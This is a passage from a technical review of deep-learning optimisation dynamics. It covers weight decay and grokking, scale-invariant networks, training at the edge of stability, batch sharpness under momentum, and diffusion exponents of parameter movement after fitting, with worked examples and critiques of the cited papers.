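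The theorem assumes that the loss has three continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU, and that the weights' path stays bounded without weight decay. The second condition excludes classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly, because cross-entropy then drives the weights to infinity. The stationary points connected to the end of the first phase must also form a smooth manifold of local minima, where the non-zero Hessian eigenvalues all exceed some positive constant.

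The second phase approaches points where the norm has zero slope along the manifold, so it may not find the fitted solution with the smallest norm. If it converges to a strict local minimum of the norm, training with a small enough α ends close to that point.

At a realistic α, the two phases can overlap. In a linear model, weight decay shrinks the fitted value along a restoring direction with curvature λ to a fraction λ/(λ + α) of its original size. With α = 0.01, 99% of the value remains when the curvature is 1, but only 1% remains when it is 0.0001. Most measured Hessian eigenvalues are close to zero, so in a real network weight decay may undo part of the fit in many directions as well as moving the parameters along the manifold.

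Boursier and colleagues tested the prediction by recovering a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half its entries. They wrote the matrix as UVᵀ and trained U and V, each with 10 columns, with α = 0.001. The smallest possible value of |U|² + |V|² for a given matrix is twice the sum of its singular values, so lowering the norm favours low rank. The training loss quickly fell to about zero at a solution with many large singular values. Much later, all but three of these decayed, and by time 10,000 the result matched the true matrix. The experiment goes beyond the proof, which must exclude degenerate points, including the low-rank solutions that training approaches in the second phase.

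A ReLU network with 100 hidden units behaved similarly, although the theorem doesn't cover it. The task was to learn a sum of three ReLU functions from 10 points. The training loss was almost zero by time 1, but the network didn't produce a simple curve close to the true function until about time 100,000.

### Grokking

Grokking is a sudden rise in test accuracy long after training accuracy is perfect. Power and colleagues named it in 2022 after seeing it in a small transformer trained with weight decay on modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number). Boursier and colleagues attribute the delay to the slow second phase. Their theorem explains why the norm falls late, but whether a lower norm improves predictions depends on the task.

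In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat tested the explanation by training small two-layer ReLU networks on modular addition with squared loss. Musat compared each parameter update with an estimate of the direction along the manifold that lowers the norm fastest. The two agreed best while test performance was improving.

In a second experiment, Musat removed the training loss and updated only the first layer, using a formula that assumes the second layer always fits the training data exactly with the smallest possible weights. With p = 37 and 512 hidden units, test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps and became perfect after about 2,000, although the training loss was zero throughout. The first layer also arranged the numbers in circles, as networks that solve this task normally do. At least in this simplified version of training, movement among fitted solutions is enough to produce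 a delay followed by a sharp rise in test accuracy.

If weight decay sets the pace, the delay should be proportional to 1/α. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) tested this on modular addition with p = 97 and η = 0.001, using ten runs for each value of α:

| α | Runs that grokked | Average steps to grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | – |
| 0.01 | 0 | – |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 4,900 |
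| 0.5 | 10 | 3,150 |
| 1 | 10 | 2,100 |
| 2 | 3 | 43,667 |
| 5 | 0 | – |

Raising α from 0.1 to 1 cut the time by a factor of six rather than the expected ten. The paper's full formula also accounts for how far the norm has to fall, but the adjusted delay, which should have been constant, still dropped from 625 to 434. Under the rule, grokking at α = 0.01 would take more than 100,000 steps, so those runs may have been too short. At α = 5, weight decay was probably too strong for the network to fit the data.

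In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim (2026) solves the case of linear models trained with momentum. When weight decay is weak, the delay before grokking is proportional to (1 − β)/(ηα), where β is the momentum coefficient, so the usual β = 0.9 makes grokking about ten times faster than training without momentum. Measured delays in modular addition followed the same rule.

The weight norm itself is a less certain explanation for grokking. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026), networks trained with α = 3 grokked at norms of 48.7 to 49.1 across a tenfold range of learning rates, while the time to grok varied sevenfold. But the norm at grokking rose to about 63 at α = 0.3, so the threshold is not universal. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports that, in a control experiment with matched norms, a fall in spectral entropy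 gave better warning of grokking than the norm did. Spectral entropy measures how many directions the network's internal representations spread over.

In classification, grokking also occurs without weight decay, though Boursier and colleagues cite work in which it came later and less sharply without it. They know of no case of grokking without weight decay in regression, but Blanc and colleagues' matrix experiment comes close, using label noise instead.

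### Extensions to transformers and test error

A transformer's attention layer sets how much weight each position in the input gets. In *Grokking as Structural Inference*, Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026) argue that a low norm is not enough for correct predictions if this layer gives too little weight to the positions that determine the answer. If two inputs differ in only one such position, the layer's outputs differ in proportion to the weight on that position. The later layers can produce different predictions for the two inputs only if they amplify small differences strongly, which a limit on their norm prevents. Correct predictions on all inputs therefore require enough attention on every relevant position. The converse, that low norm and correct attention together are sufficient, rests on an extra assumption about how the later layers train.

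This was tested in a transformer with one layer and one attention head on addition modulo 113. When the norm of the later layers was fixed at a suitable value but attention was forced onto irrelevant positions, test accuracy stayed at chance. When attention was forced onto the right positions but the norm was left free, the network generalised only partly. It generalised perfectly when attention was forced onto the right positions and the norm was fixed at a suitable value.

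Hidajat and colleagues also explain the delay differently from the two-phase theorem. Once the later layers have memorised the data, the loss is so low that the attention layer receives almost no gradient. Attention improves only after weight decay has eroded the memorised solution enough to raise the training loss slightly, which takes on the order of 1/(ηα) steps. In their account, the network generalises because weight decay moves it far enough from the fitted solutions for the training loss to provide a useful gradient again. They shortened the delay by adding a penalty that pulled attention towards the right positions.

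In *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) track the test error directly under full-batch gradient descent with finite steps. They divide the input space into cells around the training examples and split the error into three parts: how poorly the examples represent their cells, how poorly the network fits the examples, and how much its output varies within each cell. Apart from leftover terms, their bound on the third part is multiplied by 1 − 2ηα at each step. Grokking then occurs if the network fits the data early and stays near fitted solutions long enough for its output to become smoother.

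One leftover term is of order η/α, so the bound is informative only if the learning rate η is small compared with the weight-decay coefficient α. The modular-addition runs that grokked reliably met this condition, with η = 0.001 and α between 0.1 and 1. The theory also assumes that fitted solutions separate the starting point from the origin, so that the path can't avoid them.

### Does the network search for a better algorithm?

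Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a network trained on modular addition and found that the parts that carry out the general algorithm began forming almost from the start of training. These parts developed alongside the memorised answers, and test loss improved noticeably only when they were nearly complete. The blog post *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* describes this work and argues that it contradicts a common picture of grokking, in which the network memorises the data, wanders around the floor of one basin of the loss surface, and eventually finds a path by chance to a basin with a better algorithm.

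In the two-phase theorem, too, weight decay moves the network in a definite direction at every moment rather than letting it wander, and the network's outputs on new inputs change gradually. A classifier's test accuracy can still jump, because an example counts as correct only once the right class has the highest score. Even in the three-weight model, the weights (3, 0, 0) are the sum of two parts: (1, 1, 1), which adds correctly, and (2, −1, −1), which contributes nothing on the training example but distorts the output on most other inputs. Weight decay removes the second part and leaves the first almost untouched.

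The theorem doesn't explain why following the training loss in the first phase would lead the network to start building a general algorithm alongside a memorised one. It also doesn't prove that the general algorithm for modular addition has the smaller norm. Neither Musat's proof nor that of Boursier and colleagues covers cross-entropy loss, which still has a gradient after the network memorises the training data.

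A commenter on the post defended a version of the basin picture in which the network passes through dozens of basins on a mostly connected zero-loss surface, entering a new one whenever it gains or loses part of its internal mechanisms. The disagreement is partly about the word "basin". If no barriers separate these regions, weight decay alone can move a network from one to the next, and the post's objection applies only to the idea that the network has to get there by chance.

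### Networks that ignore the scale of their weights

Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals to a standard size. Multiplying all the weights that feed into such a layer by a positive constant leaves the output unchanged. For these weights, the direction toward or away from the origin is therefore flat, whether or not the network fits its data. If all of a network's weights feed into such layers, the weight decay step itself shrinks them without changing the function, and no fitted solution has the smallest norm because it can always be shrunk further.

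Weight decay still affects training because it changes the weights' norm r, which determines how far a step turns them. Doubling the weights halves the gradient, and a step of a given length turns a vector twice as long through half the angle. The angle is therefore proportional to η/r², where η is the learning rate. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) credits van Laarhoven (2017) with identifying this effective learning rate and a norm at which the weights settle.

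The gradient g on any mini-batch is perpendicular to the weights, since rescaling them doesn't change the loss. By Pythagoras' theorem, a gradient step always makes the weight vector longer, while weight decay makes it shorter:

new r² = (1 − ηα)² r² + η²|g|²

The two effects balance when the average of r² is η²/(2ηα − η²α²) times the average of |g|². *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (Itin, 2026) proves that this relation holds exactly for any group of scale-invariant weights in a stationary state, even when other parts of the network are also training. With momentum, the two effects still balance, but the formula is different.

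Let G be the typical length of the gradient when r = 1, so that |g| = G/r. For small ηα, the balance is then roughly

r⁴ = ηG²/(2α)

and each step turns the weights by an angle of about √(2ηα), whatever the value of G. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.0005, that is 0.01 radians, or 0.6 degrees. If G stays constant, the gap between r⁴ and its settled value shrinks by a factor of e in about 1/(4ηα) = 5,000 steps. Turns in random directions add up to about one radian in 1/(2ηα) = 10,000 steps. Both times depend only on the product ηα.

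Itin derives this dependence from an exact symmetry. Suppose the scale-invariant weights start twice as large and are trained with a learning rate four times higher and a weight-decay coefficient four times lower. With the same sequence of mini-batches, SGD then keeps these weights twice as large at every step but pointing in the same directions, so the network's predictions are identical. Other parameters, such as those of an ordinary output layer, must keep their original settings. Clipping the gradient norm over the whole network breaks the symmetry.

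This symmetry explains a result from earlier work that compared such networks to an ideal gas, treating weight decay as the pressure and half the squared norm as the volume. The gas law with constant noise failed, but a relation between entropy, learning rate and weight decay held to within about 3% in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Itin shows that this relation follows from the rescaling and would hold even if the weights were not in thermal equilibrium.

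The weight norm r can settle only if the gradients persist. If the network fitted every example exactly and all gradients vanished, weight decay would keep shrinking the weights. This would raise the effective learning rate η/r² until the steps began to overshoot and the gradients returned.

### Fast equilibrium

*Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses* (2020) conjectured that after about 1/(ηα) steps, the distribution of a normalised network's outputs on any given input no longer depends on its starting parameters, though the parameters themselves might. Older estimates of how long SGD takes to reach equilibrium are exponential in 1/√(ηα) for such networks. With ηα = 0.00005 and ignoring constants, the conjecture gives 20,000 steps and the older estimates give about 10⁶¹.

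Li, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Fast Equilibrium of SGD in Generic Situations*, reconcile the two figures using a continuous-time model of SGD. They prove that for nearly all starting directions, the weights quickly approach a distribution that is concentrated on the minima of the basin where they started and doesn't depend on the starting point within it. The weights then very probably stay in that basin for an exponentially long time, so the equilibrium seen in practice is local and temporary. Two runs that start in different basins can therefore keep different output distributions, so the trained network depends more on its starting weights than the conjecture suggests.

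Earlier proofs needed further assumptions, such as a single basin or isolated minima. Li, Wang and Wang still assume that the minima form smooth manifolds and that the noise can push the weights in every direction along these manifolds, except those that only rescale the weights. Once a network fits every example exactly, neither mini-batch noise nor label noise meets this condition on the noise. The theorem therefore describes normalised networks whose gradients keep some randomness in the flat directions.

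## What happens when training runs at the limit of stability?

Most of the theory about drift along the solution manifold assumes a learning rate η small enough that SGD hardly overshoots. This assumption fails as the sharpness approaches 2/η, the stability limit for gradient descent. Networks often end up close to this limit because training tends to raise the sharpness until it gets there.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, documented training at the limit of stability for full-batch gradient descent. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using squared loss. With a learning rate of 2/600, the sharpness rose almost throughout training but stayed below the stability limit of 600, so instability didn't cause the rise. They call this rise progressive sharpening.

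With a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 partway through training. The weights then began to jump back and forth along the sharpest direction, further each time, and after about 215 steps the loss spiked. But training didn't diverge. The sharpness hovered at or just above 200, and the loss kept falling over long periods despite many short-term rises. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

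A smaller learning rate can avoid the stability limit, but it often slows training greatly. When Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with tiny steps, its sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6, so staying below the limit would require a learning rate under 0.0009. Sharpness rose less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. The researchers could not explain why it rises.

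Training doesn't reach the limit of stability in every run. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three small image networks on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 4,096, using ten variants of SGD and learning rates from 0.0000001 upwards. The sharpness ended below its starting value at low rates and above it at intermediate rates, and followed the stability limit only at high rates. But every run lasted 200,000 steps, so the runs with low rates covered much less of the training path. At a learning rate of 0.00001, that many steps go about as far as 200 steps at 0.01. The low final sharpness therefore mostly reflects a dip early in training, and doesn't show that small learning rates lead to flatter solutions.

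### The self-correcting cycle

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why gradient descent doesn't diverge at the edge of stability. As the parameters oscillate along the sharpest direction, their displacement x adds ½x²∇S to the gradient of the loss, where S is the sharpness. This term comes from the third derivative of the loss and pushes the parameters towards lower sharpness. The label-noise drift also comes from displacement, but here the oscillation creates the extra term without any noise.

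Write y for the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Two numbers control the cycle:

- p = −∇L · ∇S is the rate at which following the training loss raises the sharpness.
- q = |∇S|² measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it.

Near the limit, each step changes x and y approximately as follows:

new x = −(1 + ηy)x

new y = y + η(p − ½qx²)

While x is small, the sharpness rises by ηp per step. Once it passes the limit of 2/η, y is positive and x grows, changing sign at every step. With η = 0.01 and a sharpness of 202, for instance, the oscillation doubles about every 35 steps. When x² exceeds 2p/q, the sharpness starts to fall. The oscillation keeps growing until the sharpness drops below 2/η. It then shrinks, and the sharpness can rise again.

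Progress continues in the other directions. Damian and colleagues prove that, for a limited time, gradient descent stays close to a path that lowers the training loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. The proof assumes that p is positive along this path and that only one eigenvalue is near the limit, although real networks can have several near it at once.

### Moving along the manifold without noise

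On the solution manifold the gradient of the training loss is zero, so p is zero and nothing raises the sharpness. The oscillation can still lower it. MacDonald, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, separate the motion into an oscillation across the manifold and a movement along it. If x is the distance from the manifold and λ the sharpness at the nearest solution, each step moves that solution by about

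−½ηx² · ∇ᴹλ

where ∇ᴹ is again the gradient along the manifold. This is gradient descent on the sharpness, with a step size set by the oscillation.

The two-parameter network with solutions uv = 1 shows the effect. With η = 0.5, the sharpness limit is 4. Suppose gradient descent starts at (2, 0.55), where the output is 0.1 above its target. The solution with the same imbalance u² − v² has a sharpness of about 4.20, slightly too high to be stable, so the error alternates in sign and grows, reaching about 0.2 after 11 steps. As under label noise, errors of either sign shrink the imbalance, so the parameters also move towards the flatter middle of the curve. Once the solution with the current imbalance has a sharpness below 4, the error starts to shrink. Gradient descent converges to about (1.86, 0.54), where the sharpness is 3.76.

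It stops well short of the flattest solution, (1, 1), because the movement along the curve dies out with the oscillation. MacDonald and colleagues prove that the outcome depends on how η compares with 2/λ*, where λ* is the lowest sharpness on the manifold:

| Learning rate | Long-run behaviour | In the two-parameter network |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2/λ* | Exponential convergence to a solution that isn't the flattest | η below 1 |
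| Equal to 2/λ* | Slow convergence to the flattest solution, with the distance shrinking as 1/√t after t steps | η = 1 |
| Slightly above 2/λ* | Endless oscillation between two points on either side of the flattest solution | At η = 1.05, the output alternates between about 1.19 and 0.76 |

In the last case, the parameters end up centred on the flattest solution but never fit the data exactly.

These theorems require gradient descent to start near the manifold and, for the convergence rates, near its flattest point. They also assume that the sharpness along the manifold is bowl-shaped around that point, which MacDonald and colleagues prove for networks that multiply single numbers together. The main restriction is that the theorems allow only one fitting condition, so a network with one output can have only one training example. With many restoring directions, gradient descent at the edge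 of stability pushes down only the eigenvalues that reach the limit, whereas label noise pushes on all of them.

### Batch sharpness

With small batches, the full-batch sharpness usually levels off below 2/η. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, propose that another quantity reaches the limit instead. Let L_B be the loss on a mini-batch and H_B its Hessian. They define batch sharpness as

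average of ∇L_Bᵀ H_B ∇L_B, divided by average of |∇L_B|²

with both averages taken over all possible mini-batches. This is the curvature of the mini-batch loss along that mini-batch's own gradient, with more weight on batches with large gradients.

To see why 2/η matters, consider how a step changes the loss on the batch that produced it. In the quadratic approximation, the change is

−η|∇L_B|² + ½η² ∇L_Bᵀ H_B ∇L_B

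On average, this is positive exactly when batch sharpness exceeds 2/η. Steps then overshoot so far that they typically raise the loss instead of lowering it.

Batch sharpness is also related to the Hessian trace. Near an interpolating solution with squared loss and a batch size of 1, the curvature along example i's gradient is |gᵢ|², where gᵢ is the gradient of the network's output on that example. If all the output gradients have the same length, batch sharpness equals the trace. The full-batch sharpness is only the largest of the eigenvalues that add up to the trace, so it can be much lower.

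Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 512 units, a five-layer convolutional network and a 14-layer residual network on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, using squared loss. Batch sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed near that value across a range of batch sizes and learning rates. The full-batch sharpness levelled off at a lower value, which was always lower still for smaller batches. They found similar behaviour with 32,000 images and on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

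A quantity can hover at 2/η even when training isn't close to instability. If the formula for batch sharpness uses the full-batch Hessian and divides by the squared length of the full gradient, the result is about 2/η whenever noise has stopped the training loss from falling, even in a flat valley. Andreyev and Beneventano therefore tested for instability by raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size during training. Once batch sharpness had reached 2/η, either change made the loss spike, and batch sharpness then settled at the limit for the new learning rate. Neither change caused such a spike earlier in training. The full-batch sharpness was below both the old and the new limits, so it couldn't have predicted the spikes.

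The theory behind batch sharpness is less secure. In the earlier example with curvatures 1 and 3 and a batch size of 1, a displacement x gives gradients x and 3x, so batch sharpness is (1 + 27)/(1 + 9) = 2.8, compared with a full-batch sharpness of 2. Batch sharpness equals 2/η at a learning rate of about 0.71, but the solution is stable in mean square up to 0.8. Between these rates, steps on average raise the loss on their own batch, while the expected squared distance from the solution still shrinks.

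Andreyev and Beneventano state a theorem that the average squared mini-batch gradient grows exponentially if batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by more than an absolute constant times η. This example contradicts the theorem, because at η = 0.75 batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by 0.13, yet the average squared gradient falls by 19% per step. A larger constant would not fix this, since SGD would behave identically if the curvatures were 1,000 times larger and η 1,000 times smaller, but the excess would be 133 and the required margin would be 1,000 times smaller. The evidence therefore supports batch sharpness more as an empirical marker of the edge than as an exact criterion.

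They also warn against replacing mini-batch noise with generic noise. They compared SGD at a batch size of 16 with full-batch gradient descent plus several kinds of random noise. Noise of equal strength in all directions, or with a separate strength for each parameter, left the sharpness at about 2/η. Randomly reweighting the training examples lowered it, as SGD does. Reweighting changes both the gradient and the curvature from step to step, whereas added noise changes only the gradient. Standard continuous-time models usually include only the average Hessian, so they can't predict the lower sharpness that SGD reaches.

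### The stochastic sharpness gap

How far below 2/η does the full-batch sharpness settle? Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, derive an answer by adding gradient noise to the self-correcting cycle. If ζ is the noise along the sharpest direction, the displacement follows

new x = −(1 + ηy)x − ηζ

For the sharpness to stop changing on average, the average of x² must be 2p/q, with or without noise. Noise supplies part of this oscillation, so the sharpness has to sit below 2/η, where the existing oscillation shrinks at each step and makes room for the new noise. If σ² is now the variance of ζ, the balance is

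2p/q = (1 + ηy)² · 2p/q + η²σ²

When ηy is small, solving for y gives a gap below 2/η of

ηqσ²/(4p)

σ² is roughly proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size, so the gap should be too. The derivation treats p and q as constant and assumes that the fluctuations in x² and y are nearly uncorrelated.

Liao and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared loss and η = 0.01, so the limit was 200. In a fully connected network, the sharpness settled at 207.8 for full-batch gradient descent, 207.4 for a batch size of 1,000 and 190.8 for a batch size of 50. In a convolutional network, it settled at about 202 for the full batch and 131 for a batch size of 50. In the fully connected network, the gap in sharpness between SGD and full-batch gradient descent was roughly proportional to B^−1.27. This is steeper than predicted, but the measured noise variance also fell faster than 1/B,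 as B^−1.21.

The size of the gap is harder to check, because the formula uses the value of p on the smooth path that SGD oscillates around. When measured at the actual weights, p was often negative, so Liao and colleagues could test how the gap changes with batch size but not whether its size matches the prediction. With a batch size of 200, the gap also shrank from 4.27 to 2.29 as the learning rate η rose from 0.005 to 0.02, even though η is in the formula's numerator. They attribute this to changes in the landscape quantities.

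Their results conflict with those of Andreyev and Beneventano, who found no consistent power law between the gap and batch size across their networks. The formula also depends only on the variance of the noise along one direction, so generic noise with the same variance in that direction should lower the sharpness as much as mini-batches do. The noise experiments contradict this. The formula leaves out differences in curvature between batches, which may account for part of the gap.

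At a batch size of 100, Liao and colleagues measured a batch sharpness of about 183, below both the limit and the full-batch sharpness of about 200. Part of the discrepancy may come from their definition, which averages the curvatures computed for each batch, so batches with small gradients count as much as the rest. In the example with curvatures 1 and 3, this gives 2 instead of 2.8.

### Momentum

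*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* reports that, with momentum, batch sharpness settles near 2(1 − β)/η for small batches and near 2(1 + β)/η for large ones. With a learning rate η of 0.005 and a momentum coefficient β of 0.9, these limits are 40 and 760, compared with 400 for plain SGD. On 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, "small" meant a batch size of up to about 16, and many common batch sizes fell between the small-batch and large-batch regimes.

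In one dimension, a single formula covers the whole range. If a is the mean curvature and s² its variance between batches, mean-square stability requires

a/(1 + β) + s²/(a(1 − β)) ≤ 2/η

Momentum reduces the effect of the mean curvature but amplifies the effect of differences between batches. For curvatures of 1 and 3 and a batch size of 1, setting β to 0.9 lowers the largest stable learning rate from 0.8 to about 0.33. The same setting raises the limit for full-batch gradient descent from 1 to 1.9.

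Changing the settings during training again gave evidence that the limit was constraining training. With batch size 16 and η = 0.004, raising β from 0.9 to 0.95 halved the small-batch limit from 50 to 25, and the loss spiked. In another test, with batch size 4, momentum SGD with η = 0.001 and β = 0.9 reached about the same full-batch sharpness as plain SGD with η = 0.01. However, the two runs had different weights, even though their effective learning rates and stability limits matched. These experiments used only small image networks and squared loss, and no theorem yet links batch sharpness directly to instability under momentum.

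### After the data are fitted

Under squared loss, the cycle at the edge should fade as the network fits its data. The push towards higher sharpness, p, is proportional to the gradient of the training loss, so both p and the average squared oscillation, 2p/q, vanish at an interpolating solution. If the sharpness is still slightly above the limit there, a last burst of oscillation can lower it below the limit, as in the two-parameter example, and nothing raises it again. This fits the sharpness values Wu, Ma and E measured for gradient descent in 2018, most of which were just below 2/η. The final solution can therefore lie close to the edge even after the oscillations that held it there have stopped.

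Under cross-entropy, training often moves away from the edge of stability. As the network grows more confident, the loss's second derivative with respect to the scores becomes small, which lowers the sharpness. Cohen and colleagues saw this drop near the end of training. In Liao and colleagues' convolutional network, the sharpness under cross-entropy peaked at about 85 to 105, below the limit of 200, and fell to between 14 and 18 by step 15,000. Batch size made almost no difference to the final value, so the stability limit can't have determined it.

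The effect of lowering the learning rate depends on how much the network still has to learn. When Cohen and colleagues cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 while training at the limit of stability, the sharpness immediately began to rise from about 200 and stopped at the new limit of 300. In Andreyev and Beneventano's experiments with SGD, cutting the rate also restarted the rise, but the full-batch sharpness ended lower than in runs that used the smaller rate from the start. They used 32,000 images because sharpening resumes only if enough of the data remains to be learned.

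Once the network fits every example exactly under squared loss, cutting the learning rate should leave it where it is. The lower rate makes sharper solutions stable, but the gradient is now zero, so the network doesn't move towards them. If label noise keeps SGD moving, the network continues to drift along the manifold of solutions, but a tenfold cut in the learning rate makes the drift per step about a hundred times smaller.

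## How far do real networks move after fitting their data?

Networks often keep moving long after their accuracy has levelled off. Researchers usually measure this by recording the squared distance between the parameters at one step and those k steps later, and fitting a power law:

|θₜ₊ₖ − θₜ|² ∝ kᶜ

The number c is the diffusion exponent. If the steps point in independent random directions, their squared lengths add up and c is 1, as in Brownian motion. If every step points the same way, c is 2. Physicists call movement superdiffusion when c is above 1 and subdiffusion when c is below 1. Taking 100 times as many steps multiplies the distance by 100 when c is 2, by 10 when c is 1 and by about 3 when c is 0.5.

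The exponent alone doesn't identify the cause of the movement, because the same process can give different exponents depending on how long the measurement lasts. Suppose SGD takes random steps of length 0.01 and also drifts by 0.0001 per step in a fixed direction. After k steps, the expected squared distance is 0.0001k + 0.00000001k². The exponent, measured as the slope on a log-log plot, is about 1.1 at 1,000 steps, 1.5 at 10,000 and 1.9 at 100,000.

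Squared displacement can grow with an exponent below 1 even without any movement along the solution manifold. Under label noise with a small learning rate, the squared displacement levels off at about the same height in every restoring direction, but takes longer to do so where the curvature is lower. If the number of directions with curvature above λ is proportional to λ⁻ᵖ, with p between 0 and 1, the total squared displacement after k steps grows as kᵖ until it has leveled off in the least curved of these directions.

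### Freezing into a valley

SGD may stop moving between separate valleys of the loss surface before it has fitted the data. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained networks on MNIST and switched copies to full-batch gradient descent at many points during training. Without mini-batch noise, each copy should settle in whichever valley SGD occupied at the time of the switch. They compared which test images these copies misclassified. Comparing errors rather than weights avoids counting two networks as different when they differ only in the order of their neurons.

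Copies that branched off early could make quite different errors. Copies that branched off after a certain point, which the paper calls the freezing time, all made similar errors. Before the freezing time, copies that branched off later also reached flatter solutions with lower test loss, and after it these measures changed less. In most settings, the freezing time came no later than perfect training accuracy.

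Yang, Zhang and colleagues ran SGD 20 times at each combination of learning rate η (0.002 to 0.1) and batch size B (10 to 500). Stronger noise, meaning a higher η/B, delayed freezing, with freezing time multiplied by η to make runs comparable. They reproduced this in a simulated landscape with two valleys that flatten during training as the barrier between them grows. The noise in this model weakens as the valleys flatten, so crossings eventually become too rare to matter. Runs with stronger noise kept crossing for longer and ended in the flatter valley more often.

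Similar errors are only indirect evidence that two networks occupy the same valley. The loss rose along straight interpolation paths between the endpoints of independent runs, but a curved path can sometimes avoid such a barrier. Flatness is also hard to interpret because it kept increasing even after the switch to full-batch gradient descent. The paper partly attributes this to weights shifting between layers without changing the function. Growing confidence under cross-entropy also lowers the curvature.

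### Early measurements in image networks

In *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, Chen, Qu and Gong (2021) found that the exponent changes during training. Their main example was a 14-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD, a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1,024. They averaged squared displacements over windows of 1,000 steps. Early in training, the exponent was below 1 over short intervals and above 1 over longer ones. From about step 21,000 of 24,000, they fitted a single exponent of 0.78. They also found subdiffusion when they trained for ten times as long.

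They explain the early superdiffusion by a fractal-like loss surface, whose varying steepness causes occasional large jumps. Steady movement downhill would also give an exponent above 1. At a learning rate of 0.001, the exponent was 2 for the first 5,000 steps, as expected if the gradient barely changes direction. Even in the late stage, the exponent rose above 1 over intervals longer than 532 steps, so a slow drift may have continued beneath the fluctuations.

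In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) took five convolutional networks that had finished training on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and trained them for ten more epochs. They used momentum and the low learning rates from the end of the original training. The individual steps stayed about the same length, and the distance from the starting point kept growing as a power law. These networks had stopped improving, but they may not have fit all their training data. ResNet-18, one of the five, normally still misclassifies many ImageNet training images.

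In shorter, two-epoch runs that varied one ResNet-18 setting at a time, higher learning rates and higher momentum lowered the exponent. Batch size also affected it, but not in a consistent direction.

Their explanation treats SGD with momentum as a weight on a spring with friction. In sharply curved directions, the parameters swing back and forth, so successive movements partly cancel. In less curved directions, they return slowly without swinging. The boundary between the two lies where

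λ + α = (1 − β)² / (2η(1 + β))

with λ the curvature, α the weight-decay coefficient and β the momentum coefficient. At the default settings of η = 0.0001 and β = 0.9, the boundary is at a curvature of about 26. A tenfold increase in the learning rate lowers it to about 2.6, so more directions swing. Weight decay hardly matters here, because α was only 0.0001, and Kunin and colleagues didn't vary it.

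This explains low exponents better than high ones. Kunin and colleagues attribute superdiffusion to directions in which the parameters don't oscillate, where they expect movements to stay positively correlated for a long time. But in their formula, the correlation turns negative after about 45 steps when the curvature is 1, because the loss eventually pulls the parameters back. Faster-than-linear growth over thousands of steps therefore suggests a systematic movement that the theory leaves out. The fitted exponent also rose as they extended the run, as it would if drift were gradually becoming larger relative to diffusion.

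They also conclude that a higher learning rate slows movement through parameter space. A higher rate does lower the exponent, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the distance. In their formula, the squared length of a step grows as η². Suppose a tenfold increase in η lowers the exponent from 1.1 to 0.9. The run with the higher rate starts with squared steps 100 times larger, so if both power laws held from the first step, the run with the lower rate would need 10 billion steps to catch up.

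They also used that formula to predict the step length at every other setting from a single measurement. They take its accuracy as a sign that the networks stayed in the same quadratic basin. But the formula would also hold on a completely flat surface if the gradient noise kept the same variance, so its accuracy is weak evidence about the landscape.

### Drift, diffusion and growing weights

Under cross-entropy, the weights can keep growing after the network classifies every training example correctly, and this growth alone can give an exponent above 1. For example, suppose the loss on a single score margin m is about e⁻ᵐ when m is large. Gradient descent then increases m roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. From step 10,000, m rises by about 0.095 over the next 1,000 steps and by about 0.69 over the next 10,000. The squared change is about 53 times larger over the longer period,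 which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.7, even though this example has no noise or jumps.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues saw a sign of this growth in their MNIST runs, where test loss rose late in training while test accuracy stayed level. The network's scores had become more extreme, so its few mistakes added more to the loss. A single displacement curve combines this growth with any drift caused by noise and any random spreading.

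Starting many runs from the same checkpoint would help separate systematic movement from diffusion. The average movement of the runs gives the systematic part, and their spread around that average gives the diffusion. This method needs care at high learning rates, where nearby runs might separate even without gradient noise. Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, report hints of chaos in a network with 83 parameters trained by full-batch gradient descent, which has no such noise.

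### Representational drift

Neuroscientists have observed something similar in the brain. In the piriform cortex, which processes smells, the pattern of activity that an odour produces changes over days even though the animal still identifies the odour. The pattern changes more slowly for familiar odours. Neuroscientists call these changes representational drift, although they may be diffusion in this report's terms.

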